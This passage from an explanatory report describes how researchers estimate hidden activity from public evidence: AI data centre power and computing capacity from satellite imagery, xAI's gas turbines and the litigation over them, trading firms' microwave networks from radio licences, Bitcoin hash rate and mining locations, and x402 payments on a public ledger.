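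Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the range of power estimates. At Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI estimated each building's total power from six sources, including company statements, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At xAI's Colossus 1, estimates from cooling equipment alone ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists got closer by comparing substations. One was about the same size as a neighbouring substation that the local utility had labelled as 150 megawatts, and the utility later said that xAI would receive another 150 megawatts there.

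Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can produce a much larger error. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat per fan because they do not evaporate water. Each fan on an evaporative tower in Omaha accounts for about 15 megawatts, so the error from misidentifying the equipment grows quickly with the number of fans. The researchers noticed the error because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much power, but they might have missed one half as large.

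Forecasts are less reliable than estimates of what is already there. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025), Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt of total facility power by July 2026. A year later, its IT power figures imply that three of them probably had. Meta's Prometheus, with 676 megawatts of IT power, and Microsoft's site near Atlanta, with 636, were still below a gigawatt at the default ratio of 1.2 between total and IT power. Either construction was slower than expected or Epoch AI had lowered its estimates of their power. Its forecast that Colossus II would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2026 was close to the 1.475 million it estimated by late November.

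### How much of the world's AI computing the database covers

At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 sites in the United States with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44% of capacity. On 3 December, Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody publishes the world total, which Epoch AI estimates from chip sales.

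Consumer panels work badly for a supplier with a few large customers, but data centres are easier to count when a few sites are very large. By late November, Epoch AI's database contained 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest had 28% of that, and Colossus II alone had 8%. Researchers are likely to hear about a site of that size from several sources, and it would be hard to miss in images of the area. The database covers half of the world's AI computing. The rest is at sites that Epoch AI has not found, has not yet studied or has left out because they are small or opened before 2024.

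### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the method to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye judged that the North zone buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones looked complete and had dense cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye used the cooling model to estimate their total IT power at 286 megawatts.

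Cooling equipment shows how much power a building could use, but the building may not be running yet. Cottier and Bye therefore looked for signs of operation. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these signs to estimate that three buildings began operating in June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026, though they could have started earlier because the images are months apart. The fourth building showed no sign of operation. A local government announcement suggested that builders had finished it by September, and Epoch AI expects it to open in late December, allowing three months to install servers.

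The database lists the four buildings at 216 megawatts in total. Epoch AI got this figure by multiplying its cooling-based estimate of 286 megawatts by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area. Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the district average.

Cottier and Bye calculated the number of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter service four months after they are sold. They concluded that the three working buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and they put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they compared their count with the 907,000 Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March. Horinger would have had about 11% of them, which is plausible for one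 of the largest AI sites in China.

The type of chip matters even more here than in Omaha. Huawei's chips use much more electricity than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. If Cottier and Bye had scaled Colossus II's computing capacity down to the 170 megawatts in use at Horinger, they would have estimated about 200,000 H100-equivalents, far above the top of their range.

The main conclusion, that Colossus II had far more computing capacity than Horinger, is much more reliable than the chip count. The estimated ratio is about 14 to 1, and it would still be 8 to 1 if Horinger's capacity were at the very top of its estimated range.

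### The gas turbines in Memphis

Thermal images can show whether a machine is running as well as whether it exists. In 2025, they contradicted official statements about the power supply of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis. When the site opened in mid-2024, the local grid could not yet supply all the electricity it needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that the company applied for permits for 15 of them in January 2025.

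The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit group of lawyers, suspected that there were more turbines. At the end of March, Steve Jones photographed the site for SELC from a plane flown by volunteer pilots from SouthWings. Data Center Dynamics reported that the photographs showed 35 turbines. Local officials replied that xAI was running only 15. According to HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution*, the city's mayor, Paul Young, was repeating what xAI had told him, and the company was supposedly storing the other turbines.

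Ordinary photographs could not show how many turbines were running, because a stored turbine looks the same as a running one. In April, SELC commissioned a flight with a thermal camera, and the images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. A brief test could also warm a turbine, but xAI is very unlikely to have tested 18 extra turbines at once. SELC was campaigning against the turbines, so it had a reason to want a high number, but anyone could check the count in the published images. The images could not show how much power each turbine produced or how many hours it ran.

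Accounts differ on how many turbines xAI was allowed to have at the time. The Federation of American Scientists and Data Center Dynamics say 15 were permitted. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) said in its press release that the company had installed all 35 without a permit. The law center's account fits later events better, because the county health department did not approve 15 permanent turbines until July 2025, six months after xAI applied.

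xAI removed the extra turbines after the complaints, and a satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12. The Federation of American Scientists takes this as a sign that the company was keeping to its permit. That was true of Memphis, but xAI was by then installing turbines a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus II.

| Date | Site | Turbines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Memphis | 35 installed | Photographs from a plane |
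| April 2025 | Memphis | 33 giving off heat | Thermal images from the air |
| July 2025 | Memphis | 15 permitted | County permit |
| October 2025 | Memphis | 12 visible | Satellite image |
| January 2026 | Southaven | At least 15 running | Thermal images |
| April 2026 | Southaven | At least 27 installed | Court complaint |

#### Regulators and courts

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines would not need air permits because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months. The exemption left outsiders without the permit documents that usually describe a plant's equipment. On 15 January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made clear that turbines of this kind do need permits. DroneXL (2026) reported that thermal images taken almost two weeks later showed at least 15 still running. The EPA referred questions about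 Southaven's permits to the state, which stood by its exemption. In Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation based on thermal drone footage, a Southern Environmental Law Center lawyer complained that the Memphis health department had never acted on the earlier turbines either.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows private groups to enforce its rules. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint lists at least 27 turbines that can generate at least 495 megawatts. This gave the public an estimate of the plant's size, which a permit application would normally have provided before construction. The complaint asks for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A month after suing, the NAACP asked for an emergency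 order to stop the pollution. *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, published by Earthjustice, one of the two groups representing the NAACP, said that xAI had added more turbines since the suit was filed.

In June, the US Justice Department asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and have it dismissed, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join but could not end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen (2026) reported days later, in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, that the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government did have that power.

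On 30 October, Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She also confirmed that the NAACP was entitled to sue (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). Neither ruling decided whether xAI had broken the law.

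### Small sites and hidden cooling

Many data centres use less than 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the ones it misses could add up to a significant amount of computing. Small sites attract less news coverage, and some occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings that look like their neighbours. At Colossus II's ratio of computing to power, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power would have about 118,000 H100-equivalents. The largest data centre in the world at the end of 2024 had about 100,000, according to Epoch AI's list of past records. As chips improve, a site can add computing capacity while staying below 100 megawatts.

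The cooling model also fails when the cooling equipment is hard to see. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Some other sites keep water-cooled chillers indoors. Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less practical as AI servers use more power in less space, which would reduce the problem at the largest sites. An owner who wanted to avoid attention could still spread its chips across many small buildings, though it would probably pay more to build and connect them.

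### Unknown tenants and unknown work

AI companies rent computers from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI's entry for Omaha lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns both the buildings and the chips. Satellite images did not show Anthropic's arrival at Colossus 1, and they cannot show how tenants divide a site such as Colossus II. Electricity bills would not show this division either if the owner pays for the whole site.

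A database can also misstate a site's past tenants. Epoch AI's list of past records names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 beside entries for September 2024 and February 2025, more than a year before Anthropic moved in. The list evidently applies the current tenant to every date. A reader who took it literally would credit Anthropic with the world's largest data centre while xAI was using it to develop Grok.

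Capacity also differs from use. Epoch AI notes that AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their maximum power draw because of idle time and maintenance. Sharper, more frequent thermal images might show when a site starts up, shuts down or runs well below its capacity. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests using such images to study operating data centres.

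Satellite images, permits and heat readings would reveal much less about what the computers were doing. A chip that draws 1,000 watts gives off about 1,000 watts of heat whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or trading shares. Changes in heat over time might offer a hint, since customer demand tends to rise and fall with the working day, while a training run can continue for weeks. But an operator can hide that pattern by filling the quiet hours with other work. To find out what the computers were used for, an outsider would need information from the tenant, the owner or someone who dealt with them.

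## High-frequency trading firms traced through radio licences and exchange records

High-frequency trading firms use computers to place and withdraw orders on financial exchanges within millionths of a second. They trade mostly with other firms' computers and have no shops or consumer customers, so a card-spending panel or a count of parked cars would contain nothing about them. Outsiders have mapped much of their equipment through government radio licences, which the firms need because they send prices between exchanges by radio.

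### Why the firms build microwave links

When the price of a futures contract on US shares changes in Chicago, the prices of related shares and funds in New Jersey soon follow. The first firm to get the news to New Jersey can trade there at the old prices. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) keeps its computers in Aurora, Illinois. Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and several other exchanges keep theirs in three New Jersey data centres nearly 1,200 km away.

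Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in air. Over the 1,186 km between Aurora and the data centre in Secaucus, New Jersey, a signal would take 5.93 milliseconds through a straight fibre and 3.96 by radio. Real fibre routes also bend, which adds to the delay. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, expected microwave links to cut the delay between the two markets from 6.65 milliseconds to about 4.1. A microwave link cost roughly $8 million to build, compared with a reported $300 million for the fastest fibre cable. About 20 organisations had built or were building one.

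A microwave link is a chain of dishes on tall towers, each passing the signal to the next. Transmitters on the same frequency can interfere, so a US firm must apply to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use the licensed bands. Each licence gives the coordinates of the transmitting and receiving towers, the frequencies, and the licence's start and end dates. Anyone can search the FCC's database. Like the air permits that list a data centre's generators, these licences make details of private equipment public because the equipment could affect other people.

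### Rebuilding the Chicago–New Jersey networks

Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020), in *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks*, used the database to reconstruct the networks between Chicago and New Jersey. They first searched for business microwave stations within 10 km of the CME data centre and found 57 licence holders. They dropped those with fewer than 11 licences, leaving 29, because a chain of ten or fewer towers would need hops of more than 100 km, too long to work well. Their software then joined any two links that shared a tower to map each holder's network on any given date.

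They estimated the delay from distance alone:

one-way delay = radio distance ÷ speed of light + fibre distance ÷ (⅔ × speed of light)

The fibre term covers the short stretches between each data centre and the nearest tower, which were assumed to be straight. Where a network offered several routes, the quickest was used. On 1 April 2020, nine licence holders had a complete route between Aurora and Secaucus. The table shows the five fastest and the slowest. Its last column gives the share of links a network could lose and still have a route within 5% of the light-speed minimum.

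| Licence holder | Estimated delay (milliseconds) | Behind the fastest (microseconds) | Towers on the route | Links it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Line Networks | 3.96171 | – | 25 | 54% |
| Pierce Broadband | 3.96209 | 0.4 | 29 | 7% |
| Jefferson Microwave | 3.96597 | 4.3 | 22 | 73% |
| Blueline Comm | 3.96940 | 7.7 | 29 | 0% |
| Webline Holdings | 3.97157 | 9.9 | 27 | 85% |
| SW Networks | 4.44530 | 484 | 74 | 0% |

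New Line Networks was also the fastest to the other two New Jersey data centres. Its lead over Pierce Broadband on the Secaucus route was equivalent to about 114 metres of path. The estimates leave out the time equipment at each tower takes to pass on the signal, which isn't in the licences. Jefferson Microwave used three fewer towers than New Line, so if both had the same radios and each tower added more than 1.4 microseconds, Jefferson would have been faster. The licences are therefore better evidence of which networks were in the leading group than of their order within it.

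Because each licence is dated, Bhattacherjee and colleagues could also follow the competition over time. The shortest delay to Secaucus fell from 4.00 milliseconds in 2013 to 3.962 in 2020, close to the physical minimum of 3.955. National Tower Company built a complete route in 2013 and shortened it over the next two years, then cancelled 71 licences in 2017 and 2018 and disappeared. New Line received 55 licences in 2015, had a complete route by the start of 2016 and was the fastest by 2018. Pierce completed its route only in 2020 and immediately ranked second, with far fewer licences than the other leading networks. Judging speed by the number of licences would have ranked Pierce much too low.

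The licences also gave some clues to strategy. Webline Holdings survived even though its network was almost 10 microseconds slower than New Line's, a gap that should have put it out of business if traders used only the fastest network. Webline had more alternative routes, shorter hops and lower frequencies, all of which help a network keep working in heavy rain. Bhattacherjee and colleagues suggest that it survived because it was sometimes the fastest in bad weather, though they acknowledge that this is partly speculation.

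The researchers had more trouble working out who owned the networks. Some trading firms apply for licences under other names, and the researchers found little public information about Jefferson, Pierce or Webline. Details in the licence files suggested links to well-known network operators, but the researchers could not verify all of these and used only the names on the licences. If one firm had split its network between two licence names, they would have counted it as two networks, or missed it because neither half was complete.

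### Towers in Belgium and England

The anthropologist Alexandre Laumonier had already linked some of these names to trading firms in Europe. In *HFT in my backyard*, a series of blog posts from 2014, he traced the routes between the exchanges in Frankfurt and those near London. He pieced together parts of the routes from official Belgian files on radio sites, spoke to people in the industry and visited the towers. He identified World Class Wireless as Jump Trading, Global Connect as Flow Traders and Vigilant Global as DRW.

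One of the towers was a 243-metre mast at Houtem, near the Belgian coast, which the US Army had built in the 1970s. The Belgian government auctioned it in December 2012 with a starting price of €255,000, and Jump bought it for €5 million after three and a half hours of bidding. Everyone in the room could see from the bidding that the site mattered to at least two firms. The extra height gave only a small advantage in crossing the English Channel, and Laumonier never found anyone who understood why Jump had paid so much.

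The visits supplied details that the files lacked. Two dishes were visible at the top of the Houtem mast in early July 2014, and Laumonier photographed three in September. A commenter on his post pointed out that a firm can reserve frequencies for a link it has not built, and some of the hops in the files looked too long to work. Bhattacherjee and colleagues assumed that every active licence on a complete route was in use. That is reasonable for a costly chain of rented towers, but confirming that the dishes are there requires looking at the towers.

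In England, firms also need planning permission for new masts, so their plans can become public before they build. Themis Trading, a US brokerage, praised Ash Parish Council in February 2016 for opposing Vigilant's proposed tower at Richborough and recommended Laumonier's posts on the dispute.

A chain of towers between two exchanges leaves little doubt about its general purpose, while satellite images of a data centre show less about the work done inside. But readers of Laumonier's post, some of them apparently traders, disagreed about which trades the London–Frankfurt route was for. One suggested exchange-traded funds. Another thought the route was worth little in itself and that traders should ask about the connections to Chicago.

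### Trading races in the London Stock Exchange's records

Researchers needed records from an exchange to see how firms used their speed. Suppose a trader has offered to sell shares at £10.00 when news from another market makes them worth £10.02. Other firms rush to buy at £10.00 while the trader rushes to cancel the offer. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins. If a buyer wins, economists call the trade latency arbitrage (latency means delay).

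Ordinary market data show orders, cancellations and completed trades but not failed attempts, so outsiders cannot see firms racing for the same trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include the failed attempts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where O'Neill worked, had requested the records under Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, which lets it demand information. They contained about 2.2 billion messages for the 350 largest companies on the UK market, over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock at the edge of the exchange's network timed every message to the microsecond.

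Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel in the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The maximum gap varied with how busy the exchange's computers were, but it was typically about 200 microseconds and never more than 500.

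Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would be expected to produce no more than about four a day. Most commonly, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in a typical large company's shares took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the day's trading volume.

Six firms won 82% of the races in these companies and also had about 85% of the losses. In the records, four of the six mainly took other traders' offers, while the other two also made many offers of their own.

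| Group | Races won | Share of race volume it took | Share of race volume it had offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms that mainly took offers | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| Two firms that did both | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| All other participants | 18% | 21% | 58% |

The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later, but the total was still large. Traders who make offers expect to lose some of these races, so they set slightly worse prices for everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that this costs 0.0053% of trading outside the races, or £53 on £1 million of shares, and that a market designed to prevent races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. One such design collects orders over a short interval and matches them together.

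Aquilina and colleagues estimated that latency arbitrage puts about £60 million a year at stake in UK shares and $5 billion in shares worldwide. The global figure is much less certain because it extends nine weeks of London data to other markets. It ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how far apart in time two messages could be and still count as a race. An industry lobbyist had called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, and the author Michael Lewis had called the market rigged. Aquilina and colleagues saw some truth in both views, since the cost is too small for households to worry about but matters to large investors.

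### Who could see equipment and who could see conduct

Anyone with an internet connection could have repeated the licence study, and Bhattacherjee and colleagues published their code and data. The race study depended on the legal powers of a regulator, the FCA, which first published the results in January 2020, more than four years after the trades.

Aquilina and colleagues knew the identities of the firms in the race study but published only numbers, so readers can't tell whether Jump, Optiver or any other firm that Laumonier traced was among the six. Because the data were privileged, the researchers were also wary of examining individual strategies in more detail than they needed. The exchange's records were incomplete too, since a firm that bought shares in London might have sold them on another exchange. The researchers therefore estimated profits from later market prices instead of actual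 sales.

Researchers can learn something about conduct without such access. Laughlin and colleagues combined delays calculated from licences with public trading records to track how the delay between Chicago and New York had shrunk. In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) studied periods when bad weather disrupted the microwave links and removed the fastest traders' advantage. Trading costs fell during the disruptions, which fits the finding that races make trading more expensive. But this method shows the combined effect of all the fast firms, so it can't distinguish a firm that mainly takes offers from one that also makes them.

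### Leased capacity, fibre and shortwave

A firm that runs its own microwave link in the licensed US bands still needs FCC licences. Firms still have reason to run these links, because Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2022), in *cISP*, found that microwave networks were reliably faster than fibre even in bad weather. But a firm that rents capacity on somebody else's towers doesn't need its own licence, so the licence database wouldn't identify it. In *60 ms cross-continent* (2020), an email discussion among network engineers, a seller of such routes said that a small circuit between the CME and Secaucus cost $20,000 to $185,000 a month.

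Leasing is an old practice in this business. Laumonier found that Jump shared its European network with Perseus, a provider that had customers of its own. He calculated that a small packet of data took about 6 microseconds to enter the link, so a customer whose packet arrived just behind another's would lose far more time than the gap between New Line and Pierce. A delay estimated from tower positions is therefore the shortest a network can offer, and some users may face much longer delays. The exchange operator Euronext also planned a shared link for banks between London and its main data centre in Italy, according to *Euronext microwave link aims to cut HFT advantage in Europe*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net.

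Fibre needs no radio licence. Lightwave's *High-frequency traders using hollow core fiber* (2020) reported that trading firms were already using hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air instead of glass. One kilometre of it saves about 1.7 microseconds compared with ordinary fibre. If Pierce had laid a single kilometre of hollow-core fibre between a tower and a data centre, it could have overtaken New Line without changing anything in the FCC's database. Kendall's *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* (2026) reports an analyst firm's view that high costs and limited production will delay wider use for years. Ordinary fibre remains in use on long routes across oceans, where nobody can build a chain of towers. In November 2026, Telecompaper's *Avelacom launches fibre route between Sydney and CME data centre in Illinois* reported a new commercial service with a round trip of 170.85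 milliseconds.

Shortwave radio can also cross oceans, because the upper atmosphere reflects the signal back to the ground. It carries little data but needs no towers along the way, so a transmitter licence does not reveal the route the way a chain of microwave licences does. Outsiders have still traced some of the stations. In his introduction to *Shortwave Trading* (2018), a guest post by a Chicago resident who signed himself Bob, Laumonier said he had found at least five trading firms behind the shell names, partly through UK public records.

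In April 2023, the Shortwave Modernization Coalition (2023), a group of seven companies including Jump, Optiver and DRW, asked the FCC for permanent rights to send data by shortwave. The companies had been using experimental licences, which forbid them to charge for the service. The licence holder is therefore more likely to be the actual user than on a microwave link, even if it files under another name. The petition was still pending in early 2026, according to Radio World's *Financial Traders Seek Permanency for Shortwave Data*. Amateur radio operators objected that the experimental stations transmitted at unknown times and on changing frequencies, which made interference hard to trace. Several of the stations did not have to identify themselves on air until the FCC revoked their exemptions in December 2025.

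## Bitcoin miners and paying software agents on public ledgers

Researchers could map high-frequency traders' radio networks from public licences, but they needed a regulator's legal powers to see how the firms traded. Bitcoin mining and some payments between computer programs are more visible because public ledgers record them. These ledgers are shared databases of transactions that anyone can download and check. Consumer panels contain almost nothing about either activity.

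### Calculating hash rate from the ledger

Bitcoin transactions enter the ledger in batches called blocks. To add a block, miners run specialised chips that repeatedly put the block's data through a formula, changing a small part each time, until the result falls below a set limit. Each attempt is called a hash. The first miner to succeed receives new bitcoins. Nobody can predict which attempt will work, so a miner's chance of success depends only on how many hashes its machines make.

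A number called the difficulty determines how low the result must be. At a difficulty of 1, about one hash in 2³² (4.3 billion) succeeds. At any other difficulty, a block takes an average of difficulty × 2³² hashes. Dividing by the average time between blocks gives the hash rate, the number of hashes all the world's miners make each second:

hash rate = difficulty × 2³² ÷ average seconds per block

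BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives the inputs for 14–27 November 2026. The difficulty was 134.82 trillion and blocks arrived every 9 minutes 18 seconds, or 558 seconds:

134.82 trillion × 2³² ÷ 558 = 1.038 × 10²¹ hashes a second

That is 1,038 exahashes a second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion hashes. The network resets the mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes, and the reset on 27 November raised the difficulty by 7.61%.

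Luck affects how quickly miners find blocks, but over 2,016 blocks the typical error in the estimate is only about 2%. The formula is useless over a single block. *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026), a Taiwanese news article from 品傳媒, reports that miners went more than 98 minutes without finding a block on 26 November. The formula gives 98 EH/s for that gap alone, which would mean that nine-tenths of the world's miners had switched off. At that month's pace, chance alone would produce a gap this long once or twice a year.

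Over longer periods, the ledger tracks the industry's growth and decline well. According to the analysis firm Glassnode, cited by 品傳媒, the hash rate had fallen by about 8% in a year, the first annual decline since China banned mining in 2021. Glassnode attributed the drop to a lower bitcoin price, which led miners to turn off their less efficient machines.

### From hash rate to electricity

The ledger doesn't show how much electricity each hash took, which depends on the machine, so researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance publish a range of estimates. For the lower limit, they assume that every miner uses the most efficient machine available, and for the upper limit, the least efficient machine that still earns more than its electricity costs at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. For the central estimate, they assume a mix of machines.

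Figures from November 23 illustrate the method. The average hash rate that day was 1,033 EH/s, and miners earned $29.36 for each thousandth of an exahash per second. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used about 24.5 joules per trillion hashes would just cover its electricity. The network would draw 25 gigawatts, or about 221 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, if every machine were that inefficient, and about 90 TWh a year if every machine used 10 joules, which is close to the best available. Cambridge also adds an allowance for cooling and other overheads.

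Its range for 2023 was similarly wide, from 67 to 240 TWh, with a central estimate of 120 TWh. In August 2023, the researchers changed how they estimated the mix of machines, which cut their central figure for 2021 from 104 to 89 TWh. The hash rate for 2021 did not change, so the correction came entirely from the equipment assumptions.

### China's disappearance from the mining map

Cambridge relied on mining pools to find out where miners were. Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' hashes and shares out the rewards. A pool can see each member's internet address, which usually indicates a country. Cambridge collected country totals from a few large pools and assumed that the rest of the network had the same distribution. When it launched its map in 2020, the pools covered about 37% of the world's hash rate.

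| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% | 4% | 1% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% | 8% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% | 18% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% | 13% |

The Chinese government announced a crackdown in May 2021, and provincial authorities closed mines over the following weeks. Cambridge's data showed no mining in China in July or August. In September, China's share jumped to 22%, or about 30 EH/s.

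Miners could hardly have installed that many machines in a month, during a ban. Cambridge concluded that many miners had probably never stopped and had hidden their location by connecting through servers abroad. By September, they apparently felt safe enough to use servers inside China. Cambridge also suspected that connections through foreign servers explained the surprisingly high shares of Germany and Ireland, where it knew of no large mines.

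The ledger suggests that the closures were nevertheless real and large. The world's hash rate fell by about half between May and early July, roughly in line with China's earlier share. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that mining difficulty took 253 days to regain its previous high. Pool data probably overstated the fall in China's mining, because the ban gave miners a reason to hide that they were still operating there.

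China has remained an important mining country. Luxor, a mining services company, estimated China's share of global hash rate at about 14% in October 2025, while the data firm CryptoQuant estimated 15–20%. Assuming ten-minute blocks, the mining difficulty at the end of that month, 155.97 trillion, implies a global hash rate of about 1,116 EH/s. By Luxor's estimate, China had some 156 EH/s of this, five times what Cambridge had attributed to it in September 2021. These estimates also depend partly on information from the industry, and miners in China have good reason to stay hidden.

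### The US survey that miners stopped

In January 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a government statistics agency, tried to collect this information directly from miners. It obtained emergency approval to require 82 companies to report their mining sites and electricity use every month for six months. The answers would have linked company names to locations and electricity use, none of which appears in the ledger.

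Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in February, arguing that there was no emergency. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. On 1 March, the EIA agreed to abandon it, destroy any answers it had received and seek public comment before trying again.

The EIA had already published a rough estimate that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity. The agency multiplied Cambridge's range for worldwide mining electricity use in 2023 by 38%, the US share in January 2022. Its estimate therefore depended on two-year-old location data from mining pools, the kind of data that had shown no mining in China. The EIA had also identified 137 US mining facilities and found the maximum power use of 101 of them, totaling 10.3 gigawatts.

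Cambridge later used a voluntary survey, and in April 2025 it reported answers from 49 mining companies. They had 48% of the world's hash rate, about 75% of it in the United States. The 75% figure can't represent the whole industry, since companies mining secretly in China were unlikely to answer. But if the answers were accurate, the United States had at least 36% of the world total (75% of 48%), which is close to its share in the old pool data.

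### How one x402 payment works

x402 is a protocol, or set of technical rules, that lets one program pay another over the web. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which web engineers reserved in the 1990s for a payment system that never arrived. Visa, which studied the protocol with the data firm Artemis, credits its development to Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, and the internet company Cloudflare. Coinbase launched it in May 2025.

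Buyers usually pay in USDC, a digital token that its issuer redeems for one US dollar. Suppose a software agent wants to buy a weather forecast for one cent. Based on the account by Coinbase, the payment would go as follows:

1. The agent requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer one cent and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
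4. The server asks a facilitator, a firm that handles payments for sellers, to check the authorisation.
5. The server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to complete the payment.
6. The facilitator sends the transfer to a blockchain, the type of public ledger that Bitcoin also uses, and pays the network's fee.
7. The server sends the forecast to the agent.

Cloudflare notes that the buyer needs only a crypto wallet (software that holds its funds and signs payments), not an account with the seller. The ledger shows each payment's time and amount, and the addresses of the buyer, seller and facilitator. It doesn't show what the buyer requested or whether the seller delivered it.

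The ledger doesn't label the transfer as x402 either, so analysts have to decide which transfers to count. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Signed authorisations of the kind x402 uses moved $772 million in that period. Ling and colleagues counted only those sent by known facilitators, which came to 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever sent such an authorisation would have given $42.3 billion, almost a thousand times as much.

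### The autumn 2025 surge

Use of x402 rose sharply in October 2025. DL News reported almost a million payments in one week, worth $1.1 million. Ling and colleagues attribute the increase to the launch of PING, a speculative token that people could create by making x402 payments. The number of payments then grew much faster, while the number of addresses making them fell.

| Month | Payments on Base (millions) | Paying addresses | Payments per address |
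|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 4 | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 64.3 | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 43.0 | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | about 12 | 14,581 | 832 |

Three wallets made 27 million of these payments to themselves. They began on 13 November and all stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November. Payments next fell sharply on 1 January 2026, when the largest facilitator introduced a fee for each payment. Some of the busiest groups of wallets also shut down that month, so the fee may not explain the whole decline. From January to June, Base averaged about 145,500 payments a day.

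Other counts show the same rise and fall but differ on its size. BeInCrypto, citing Artemis, reports about 731,000 payments a day across several blockchains in December and 57,000 in February. The count by Ling and colleagues works out to almost 1.4 million a day in December on Base alone. PaymentsJournal gives an average of about 131,000 payments a day for one month in early 2026, worth $28,000 a day, or roughly 21 cents each.

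### Estimates of artificial volume

An owner with two wallets can pay itself as often as it likes. Some people did this to test their software. Others stood to gain from high payment counts, because public rankings ordered services by completed payments and some projects cited their activity to promote their tokens.

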